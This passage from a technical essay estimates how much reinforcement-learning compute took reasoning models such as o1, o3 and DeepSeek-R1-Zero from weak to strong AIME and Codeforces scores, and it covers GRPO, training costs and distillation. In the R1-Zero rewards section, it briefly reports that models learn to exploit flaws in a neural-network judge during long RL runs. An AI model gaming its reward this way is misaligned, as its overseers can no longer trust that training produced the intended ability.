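Small errors in reading the plots also change the slope. If each end of a curve could be two points too high or too low, the o1 slope could be anywhere from 14.5 to 18.5 points per order of magnitude, and the width between the provisional lines could be anywhere from 3.2 down to 2.5 orders. The same errors matter half as much on the o3 plot, which covers twice as many orders of magnitude, so the width stays between 2.8 and 3.2. Ord rounds the trend to a rule that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute, which gives 15 points per order and a width of 3.1.

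The width changes little if the curves are not treated as straight lines. Ord supposes that the points in the o1 panel are the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, they rise by 0.69 per order of magnitude in the o1 readings and 0.76 in the o3 readings, which makes the widths 3.0 and 2.7 orders of magnitude.

The two plots agree well, but they are not independent. Both follow the training of o1, which accounts for three of the four orders of magnitude on the o3 plot, and they may share some checkpoints. They are best treated as a single body of evidence from one company. The width is about 3 orders of magnitude on the provisional lines, and about 1.6 to 3.4 when the lines move across their bands.

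### Codeforces ratings without a compute axis

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives Codeforces ratings for the same series of models. OpenAI simulated 12 contests from late 2023 and 2024, allowing up to ten submissions per problem, and estimated each model's rating from where it would have finished among the human contestants. o1-ioi is the version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the International Olympiad in Informatics.

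| Model | Codeforces rating | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2,724 | 99.8 |

All of these models are above the lower line of 1,150. The upper line of 1,900 falls between o1 and o3, and o3 is also more than 300 points above the stricter line of 2,400. On the Elo scale, its lead of 1,051 points over o1 means it should finish ahead of o1 in more than 99% of contests. OpenAI estimates that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants in the world, although the best humans still solved more problems.

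These ratings can't show how performance scales with training compute, because the paper gives no compute figures for any of the models. The tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 comes from the AIME plot and applies to the final o3, while the o3 tested in the paper was an early checkpoint. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute that checkpoint had used or how much of it went on programming problems. If the tenfold figure did apply, the slope would be 1,051 rating points per order of magnitude, and the width between 1,150 and 1,900 would be only 0.7 orders of magnitude.

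Estimating the missing compute from AIME scores does not help. The 29.8-point AIME gap between o1-preview and o1 would correspond to about 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute at the slope of the o1 panel. The same two models are 415 points apart on Codeforces, or about 230 points per order of magnitude, which is less than a quarter of the apparent slope from o1 to o3. So either the compute estimates are wrong or something other than the amount of RL changed between the models.

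One such difference is how the models choose their submissions. Discarding bad programs and using the full selection procedure raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points without more training, three times the 134 points it had gained over o1 from additional RL on programming. The full procedure, which OpenAI's engineers designed by hand, groups programs that give the same outputs on test inputs, then ranks the groups using a learned scoring function and other checks. After more RL, o3 began doing some of this checking by itself. It often wrote a slow but simple program first, then compared its outputs with those of a faster program before submitting the faster one.

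The o3 rating also involves selection from many samples. OpenAI ranked 1,162 samples per problem with a learned scoring function before making up to ten submissions. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct. The ranked submissions solved it, whereas ten chosen at random would have done so about 5% of the time. o3 solved 11 problems on which ten random submissions would have had less than an even chance of success. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that the rating of 2,727 announced in December 2024 relied on a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of samples. A contestant rated 2,724 does not get over a thousand attempts to choose from, so the rating overstates what o3 could do with a single attempt.

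The olympiad results have similar limitations. OpenAI gave o3 the six problems from the 2024 contest after the event, and it scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The gold-medal threshold was about 360, and o1-ioi had scored 213 under the same limit. This o3 was a later version than the one in the Codeforces test, with newer training data, so the olympiad score and the Codeforces rating come from different models. Both are good evidence that o3 passed the upper line for programming, but they cannot show how much compute that took.

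### What the plots leave out

OpenAI published no absolute compute figures for either model. The RL width can be calculated without them, but the width in total training compute depends on them. As an illustration, Ord supposes that RL added 1% to o1's pretraining compute and 10% to o3's. In that case, the 3 orders of magnitude of RL compute between the two AIME lines would have raised total training compute by only 0.013 orders of magnitude, or about 3%. If o3's RL compute had instead equalled its pretraining compute, the total would have risen by 0.12 orders of magnitude, or about 30%.

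Epoch AI looked for evidence of which case is closer to the truth. It found two reasoning models from other developers with more than 10^23 FLOP of RL training, and a January 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all companies were still spending little on RL. It concludes that o1 and probably o3 used less RL compute than the total compute of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Benchmark scores do not narrow this down much. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively with less than 10^20 FLOP of RL, but Microsoft had first trained it on chains of thought written by another reasoning model.

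The plots also omit how long the model thought at each point. OpenAI wrote that for o3 it increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude. Part of the gain from o1 to o3 may therefore come from longer thinking, which takes extra compute for every answer. With the number of tokens held fixed, the curve would probably be shallower and the RL width more than 3.

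Longer attempts also affect the width in training steps. In the discussion under the online version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord considers a case where attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps completed. Compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the steps. If o1 and o3 fit this case, a width of 3 in compute would be only 1.5 in training steps. Without knowing the thinking lengths, we cannot tell how much of the width comes from longer attempts and how much from the difficulty of learning the mathematics.

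OpenAI did not report how many runs produced the points. The o1 points could be checkpoints from one run or the results of several, and the o3 plot joins at least two models, which may have had different base models and training problems. Epoch AI considers it possible that better data or algorithms caused most of the progress in reasoning models. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1. If methods had improved threefold per year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for language models in general, the correction would be about 0.16 orders of magnitude and would raise the width only from 3.0 to 3.1. But RL on language models was much newer than pretraining, and its methods may have been improving faster.

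The curve also leaves out compute spent on failed experiments. Epoch AI suggests that developing a reasoning model could take far more compute in total than the final run, because a laboratory may have to test many sets of problems and many training techniques in parallel. If experiments multiplied the compute at every point on the curve by the same factor, including them would not change the width. If most of them came before the first point, including them would reduce the width, because it would add the same large amount to the compute at both crossings. If each further step up the curve needed proportionally more trial and error than the last, including them would increase the width. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which of these happened.

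## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first curve with a published cost, January to September 2025

OpenAI's plots showed how steeply AIME scores rose with RL compute, but not how much compute OpenAI used. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores close to o1's, and R1-Zero, an experimental model it had trained by RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) plots R1-Zero's AIME score against training steps. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September, with a supplement that gave the cost of R1-Zero's training run.

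### The base model and the rewards

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind the DeepSeek-V3 chat model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before RL. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that imitating human solutions would limit the methods the model tried.

DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then gave two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of such a judge during long RL runs. It also left out proofs, which a program cannot reliably grade.

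### GRPO step by step

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer a reward r. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

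Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. All four use the tags properly, so the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean, 1.25, leaves 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives the first answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The reward for the tags has no effect here, because every answer earned it.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
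|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

In a group of four answers, a correct answer counts three times as much when it is the only correct one as when three are correct. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

This is a reason to use large groups, and DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. R1-Zero's initial AIME score was 15.6%. If a model had that chance of solving every question, four attempts would include a correct answer about half the time, and 16 attempts about 93% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower. A much weaker base model would get every answer wrong in most groups and have little to learn from.

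GRPO then adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the model being adjusted, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average, over all answers, of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the correct answer in the example contributes 1.73 at first and 2.08 once its probability has risen by 20%. Raising its probability further adds nothing, so a single lucky answer cannot change the model too much in one update. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model change a lot over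 the run.

An older algorithm, PPO, predicts the expected reward with a second network that is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and compute. Later recipes have improved on GRPO, so R1-Zero's curve reflects an early version of the method.

### The rise from 15.6% to 77.9%

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from 2.3 questions out of 15 to 11.7, according to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%. DeepSeek's standard AIME test averages 64 attempts per problem, so luck in the attempts has little effect on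 the final score.

DeepSeek's original preprint in January reported a final score of 71.0%, most likely because it covered less of the same run. Epoch AI estimated from the preprint's plots that training lasted around 8,000 steps. According to the later versions, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the score and the average answer length jumped. Some of the last 7 points therefore came from allowing the model longer answers.

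Answers had been getting longer before that change, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Epoch AI estimated that they averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps and had reached about 8,000 tokens by step 8,000. The model also checked its work more often, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this sudden increase an "aha moment", but the model was already scoring about 71% by then, so this habit cannot explain most of the improvement.

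### The width in steps and in tokens

R1-Zero finished 2.1 points below the upper line of 80%, so treating its last step as the crossing makes the width slightly too small. That error is minor compared with the uncertainty about which step crossed the lower line of 33.3%. DeepSeek published the curve as a plot without a table of scores, so the lower crossing has to be estimated from the start and end points.

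The score probably reached 33.3% before step 3,000, which makes the width at least 0.5 orders of magnitude in steps. If the score had risen by the same amount at every step, it would have reached 33.3% at about step 3,000 and 63.5% at step 8,000. The actual score rose faster at first. It was about 71% at step 8,000, and Epoch AI describes the curve as roughly log-linear in steps.

If the curve had been exactly log-linear from the first step, it would have crossed at step 14, for a width of 2.9. That is implausibly early, because DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192 and spread each round over 16 steps, so at step 14 the model was still learning from answers the base model had written. Step 100, in the seventh round, is a more reasonable early limit.

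The width in steps can be corrected for the growing length of the answers by assuming that the average length rose steadily from 500 tokens to 8,000 over the first 8,000 steps, then stayed around 10,000 for the rest of the run. Over the first 8,000 steps, this gives an average of 4,250 tokens, close to Epoch AI's figure. The 500 and the 10,000 are guesses.

| Step at which the score reached 33.3% | Width in steps | Width in tokens |
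|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The correction adds 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, so R1-Zero's width is about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude in tokens, which are a reasonable measure of RL compute within a single run. The width from OpenAI's plots is about 3, at the top of this range, so R1-Zero's curve was steeper than OpenAI's unless R1-Zero crossed the lower line within roughly its first hundred steps. Moving the upper line down to 10 questions would reduce R1-Zero's width by at least 0.1 orders of magnitude in steps and 0.2 in tokens, because the model had passed that score by about step 8,000.

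These widths apply only to this base model. DeepSeek used the same approach on Qwen2.5 32B for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0%. An older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2-Math, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps. So a similar number of steps can leave a model just short of the upper line, well short of it, or below the lower line, depending partly on what the base model could already do.

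### What the run cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 (64 × 8) of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure of 648 chips in some accounts is probably "64*8" with the multiplication sign missing, since 648 chips would have used 128,000 GPU-hours in that time.

Turning this work into the finished R1 took another 46,000 GPU-hours, which brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also leaves out salaries and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

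Published estimates of RL compute as a share of pretraining compute differ widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75%. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20%. In the table, the GPU-hour shares use Epoch AI's figure of 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining, and the FLOP shares use its figure of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the increase in total training compute, log10(1 + share), in orders of magnitude.

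| Estimate | RL compute | Share of pretraining | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% | 0.016 |
| Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero and R1 together | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% | 0.023 |
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% | 0.08 |
| Epoch AI's formula with the settings published later | about 9 × 10^21 FLOP | about 0.3% | 0.001 |

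Epoch AI calculated its estimate for the RL stage that produced R1-Zero, though it later attributed the figure to R1. DeepSeek had not yet published the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. The resulting total of 65,536 answers per step was 128 times the real number. Epoch AI had identified this assumption as its largest source of uncertainty.

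The last row of the table repeats the calculation with the real settings and the answer lengths assumed above. The model would have generated about 30 billion tokens, compared with Epoch AI's 2 trillion. Each token takes about 8 operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters, 4 to generate it and 4 to learn from it. The total is therefore about 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

By this count, RL was about 0.3% of pretraining in FLOP but 3.8% in GPU-hours, so the chips did roughly a fourteenth as much arithmetic per hour as they had in pretraining. Epoch AI had thought even a fivefold drop in efficiency unrealistic. One likely cause is time spent waiting for long answers. The run had 650 rounds of answers in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and chips that have finished shorter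 answers may sit idle until it is done. DeepSeek wrote that it used a faster text-generation method to reduce the time taken by the longest answers, which suggests that they were a bottleneck.

If the longest answers determined how long each step took from the start of training, early steps took nearly as long as later ones, and the width in GPU-hours would be closer to the width in steps than to the width in tokens.

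The choice between these estimates hardly matters for total training compute. Epoch AI's high estimate raises the total by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, and the estimate from DeepSeek's GPU-hours raises it by 0.016. Both cover the whole run, including the part before the model reached the lower line, so the width in total compute must be smaller than either increase.

### Amodei's claim

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei made the strongest early claim that gains from RL were cheap: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." If those gains covered the distance between the two AIME lines, the width would be 1 order of magnitude. But Amodei did not tie the claim to a test, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the dollar figures described a real model or were only illustrative.

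DeepSeek's costs support him on the absolute price. If every step cost the same, R1-Zero reached the lower line for less than $60,000 and came within about 2 points of the upper line for $202,000. Early steps had shorter answers and probably cost less than average, so the first figure is likely too high.

They are weaker evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase. If R1-Zero crossed the lower line at around step 1,000, the last tenfold increase in spending took it nearly all the way to the upper line, as the generous reading of Amodei's claim requires. If it crossed at step 100, the same climb took a hundredfold increase. On OpenAI's curves, ten times the compute adds about 16 points, a third of the distance between the lines. Amodei may have considered that a huge gain too. He also expected companies to raise their spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions,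 so his point was that RL was at an early, cheap stage.

### From R1-Zero to R1, and the coding results

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. After each stage, it tested the model on the AIME, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench |
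|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 50.0% |
| R1 after training on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 57.5% |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 74.0% | 1,687 | 63.5% |
| R1 after training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 64.6% |
| R1 after the final RL stage | 79.8% | 2,029 | 65.9% |

The finished R1 is almost exactly on the upper AIME line, but its scores don't give another width because it started RL well above the lower line. DeepSeek made the readable examples partly from R1-Zero's solutions, and training on them raised the base model to 59.0% before R1's first RL stage. R1's starting score therefore already benefited from R1-Zero's RL training.

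In programming, the DeepSeek-V3 chat model was rated 1,134, just under the lower line of 1,150. R1-Zero was rated 1,444, less than halfway from V3's rating to the upper line of 1,900, even though the same run took it almost to the upper line in mathematics. Most of its remaining failures were on difficult problems. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 98% of the easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. R1 solved 34% of the hard ones.

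R1 passed the upper line with a rating of 2,029 after 46,000 more GPU-hours. They add only 0.16 orders of magnitude to R1-Zero's total, but the 585-point gain did not come from RL alone. R1 also learned from worked solutions, as about 211,000 of the 800,000 examples were on coding. The ratings may be unreliable too, since the final stage added 283 rating points but only 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek calculated the ratings from ten Division 2 contests, which Codeforces designs for its lower-rated users, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. R1-Zero's coding width cannot be calculated without ratings from different points in its training.

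DeepSeek also tested R1 on newer exams, in case problems from the 2024 AIME had leaked into the training text. DeepSeek had taken its mathematics questions for RL from contests before 2023 and removed text that matched the tests, but it acknowledged that reworded copies could remain. R1 answered 11.3 of 15 questions on the 2025 AIME, or 75%. With its 143.7 on the AMC 12, that gave it an index of 256.7, above that year's highest USAMO cutoff of 251.5.

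The DeepSeek-V3 chat model's score fell from 39.2% on the 2024 AIME to 22% on the new exam. That is 3.3 questions, well below the lower line. Familiar problems may therefore have raised weaker models' scores on the 2024 exam more than R1's. If they also raised R1-Zero's early scores, the model would have crossed the lower line later on unfamiliar problems, and its width would be smaller than the estimates above.

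## Open training runs of 2025 and what the starting model contributes

The results of DeepSeek's RL method depended heavily on the starting model. Other developers have since described RL runs in enough detail to compare starting models more closely. Two of their models reached nearly the same AIME score, although one used several thousand times as much RL compute as the other. The scores were close mainly because both models had been trained on another model's solutions before RL began.

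### Nearly equal scores from unequal amounts of RL

Microsoft's RL run was very small. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning without RL, on more than 1.4 million problems with solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a short RL run on mathematics problems.

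In Nvidia's much larger run, Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025, *Llama-Nemotron*) compressed the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters. They trained the result on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RL aimed mainly at scientific reasoning to produce Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

A third group, at the University of California, Berkeley, used RL without first adding solutions from a reasoning model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems.

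| Model after RL | AIME 2024 before RL | AIME 2024 after RL | RL compute | Solutions from another model before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 74.6% | 81.3% | about 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.4 million, from o3-mini |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 74.6% | 80.8% | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | yes, from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 14.3% | 33.1% | about 4,000 GPU-hours | none added |
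| Qwen3-14B, mathematics and coding | 14.3% | 46.2% | about 5,000 GPU-hours | none added |
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | 25.9% | 28.4% | not given | none added |

The GPU-hours for the Qwen runs are inferred from curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the same scores, once against training steps and once against GPU-hours.

The Microsoft and Nvidia models started RL with the same score and finished half a point apart, but Nvidia used about 3,700 times as much RL compute. Both compute figures come from Epoch AI. Microsoft's run had 90 steps, each with 8 attempts at 64 problems, for a total of 46,080 attempts. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model wrote about 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters and 6 operations per parameter for each token, the run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. For Nvidia's run, Epoch AI assumed that the chips worked at 30% of their maximum speed.

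Nvidia's model is 18 times larger, which accounts for 1.3 of the 3.6 orders of magnitude in the gap. The 30% assumption may be too high, because R1-Zero's chips seem to have done only about a fourteenth as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining. If Nvidia's chips slowed by the same factor, the total gap would shrink to about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The two companies also wanted different things from RL. Nvidia trained until scores on reasoning tasks stopped improving, and its model rose from 66.4% to 76.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its 140,000 GPU-hours therefore produced more than the six-point gain on the AIME. Microsoft trained only on mathematics and kept the copy of the model that scored highest on AIME 2024. That copy came from step 90, and further training didn't raise the score.

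Choosing a checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score slightly inflates that score. AIME scores are also noisy, and Abdin and colleagues warn that two five-pass averages can differ by 5 to 10 points. AIME 2025 gives better evidence because it came out after Microsoft had settled its training data, and Microsoft averaged 50 passes. There, RL raised the Microsoft model's score from 63.1% to 78.0%, while Nvidia's model rose from 60.4% to 72.5%.

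Longer thinking probably produced part of Microsoft's gain. The reward penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, and it penalised correct answers for length only beyond 25,600 tokens. After RL, the model wrote about 1.5 times as many tokens per answer, which increased its inference compute. The RL problems included no coding exercises, and the model's Codeforces rating did not improve. It fell from 1,736 to 1,723, below the upper line of 1,900.

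The Berkeley runs show that the number of attempts is a poor predictor of the final score. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts. That is 36 times as many as Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, yet the Qwen model trained on mathematics finished 48 points lower. With the same problems and number of steps, Gemma gained 2.5 points, while Qwen gained 18.8.

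No run in the table shows how much RL compute it takes to get from the lower line to the upper line. The Microsoft and Nvidia models were already far above the lower line before RL began, and the Berkeley models were still far below the upper line when it ended.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Llama-Nemotron Ultra made most of its progress on the AIME before RL. Llama 3.1 405B, the chat model it came from, scored 20.0% on the 2024 exams. Training that included R1's solutions raised the score to 74.6%, and the later stages added 6.2 points, about a tenth of the total rise. The split is approximate because Nvidia began RL from an earlier checkpoint than the best-scoring one. Bercovich and colleagues had found that too much training on examples made the later RL less likely to succeed.

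Other student models made similar gains. Each "after" score in the table comes from a model trained on worked solutions, before any RL for reasoning.

| Student | Teacher | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 49B | DeepSeek-R1 | 25.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed to 253B | DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 74.6% |
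| Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 14.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-32B | 25.9% | 31.4% |

Distillation makes width unmeasurable because the student can cross the lower line thanks to RL compute used to train another developer's model. Nvidia's students only had to learn to predict the text of solutions that DeepSeek's model had found by trial and error, and they passed the lower line before doing any RL of their own. A plot of Llama-Nemotron Ultra's score against its own RL compute would start at about 75%, already above the lower line, so it would have no lower crossing from which to measure width.

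The measurement could include the teacher's RL compute as well as the student's, but one teacher can serve any number of students, and there is no agreed way to divide its compute among them. OpenAI has not disclosed the RL compute of o3-mini, the teacher for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. If it were as low as R1-Zero's, roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP, adding it would multiply the RL compute behind Phi-4-reasoning-plus by more than 200. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, adding the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and R1 would bring the total to 147,000 GPU-hours at the start of the student's RL and 287,000 at the end, an increase of 0.29 orders of magnitude if the two companies' chips are treated as equal.

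The Berkeley runs allow a direct comparison between RL and imitation, because Cheng and colleagues also trained fresh copies of both base models on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen student reached 63.0%, about 30 points more than the same model reached after 200 steps of RL on mathematics. However, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%, while RL lowered it only to 59.6%. Gemma gained much less from the same solutions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a Qwen student loses less by imitating a Qwen teacher because the two tend to approach problems more similarly.

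Imitation also seems to have a limit. Bercovich and colleagues argue that distillation brings a student only to about its teacher's level, and that only RL can take it further. AIME 2024 scores are consistent with this: Nvidia's best student scored 74.6% and its teacher, R1, scored 79.8%, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 74.6% and its teacher, o3-mini, scored 88.0% at its high thinking setting. After RL, Llama-Nemotron Ultra beat R1 by only one point on the AIME, which could be luck, but by 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

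If the ceiling is real, distillation distorts the compute requirement much more for laboratories that follow than for the one in front. Once someone has trained a model to the upper line, others can get most of the way there with little compute, but the first model to reach it can't be trained on a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's curves and R1-Zero's are therefore better guides to the width of the gap than runs that began with another model's solutions.

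### s1 and a gain without any RL

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, without RL, on just 1,000 questions with solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, and raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. On a 15-question AIME paper, that is a rise from 4 correct answers to 7.5, which crosses the lower line.

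The team chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029. After removing badly formatted items, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. They then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions on which Gemini had written long solutions. Choosing at random, or by length or variety alone, reduced the AIME score by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 questions gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000.

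Replacing the marker that ends the model's chain of thought with the word "Wait" raised the score further, from 50.0% to 56.7%, without more training. The added word often led the model to recheck its work. The benefit levelled off after about six such interventions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

Qwen2.5 32B had probably learned in pretraining most of the mathematics it needed for unfamiliar AIME problems, since a thousand solutions can hardly contain it all. From the examples, it would then mainly have learned to write longer working, try alternatives and check its results. This also fits the finding that 59 times as many examples added little.

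But s1 was still trained on solutions written by a teacher model, Gemini. Gemini scored 60.0% when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it by hand on the same 30 problems, so here too the student scored below its teacher. The 7 GPU-hours exclude the compute Google used to make Gemini capable of writing such solutions, so they cannot be compared with R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours as if both figures covered all the compute involved.

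### Whether RL adds solutions or makes them reliable

If a thousand examples can bring out so much existing ability, RL might do something similar. Yue, Chen and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On this evidence, RL made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce and made some others rarer.

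An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises its success rate on A to 95% but lowers it on B to 0.1%. If p is the success rate on a problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the two problems gives:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
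|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 81.6% |

On a single attempt, the RL-trained model is more than twice as good, so it is the better choice for someone who wants one answer. With 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and usually solves B, while the RL-trained model rarely solves B. At 1,000 attempts the gap narrows, because RL made correct solutions to B rare but still possible.

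Liu, Diao and colleagues reported a different result in *ProRL*, also in 2025. After prolonged RL training, their model could solve a broader range of problems than the base model, even when the base model had many attempts. The run used about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many GPU-hours per parameter as the Berkeley run that trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. Short RL runs may therefore understate what RL can add.

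Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their own models. They took 1,024 attempts at every problem from the base models and the RL-trained versions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base and the version trained on mathematics:

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, after RL | Pass@1,024, base | Pass@1,024, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
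| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, CodeContests contains programming problems, and BoxNet comes from the Reasoning Gym collection of reasoning tasks. The single-attempt AIME scores differ slightly from those given earlier because this test used different sampling settings and a lower limit on answer length.

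Across three RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, pass@1,024 fell in seven of nine comparisons and rose only for the two Qwen models on AIME 2025. On BoxNet it rose for all three models, with the largest gain for the Qwen model that had also trained on coding, which reached 67%. Gemma's pass@1,024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL tends to widen coverage where the base model rarely succeeds, and that the result also depends on the training problems.

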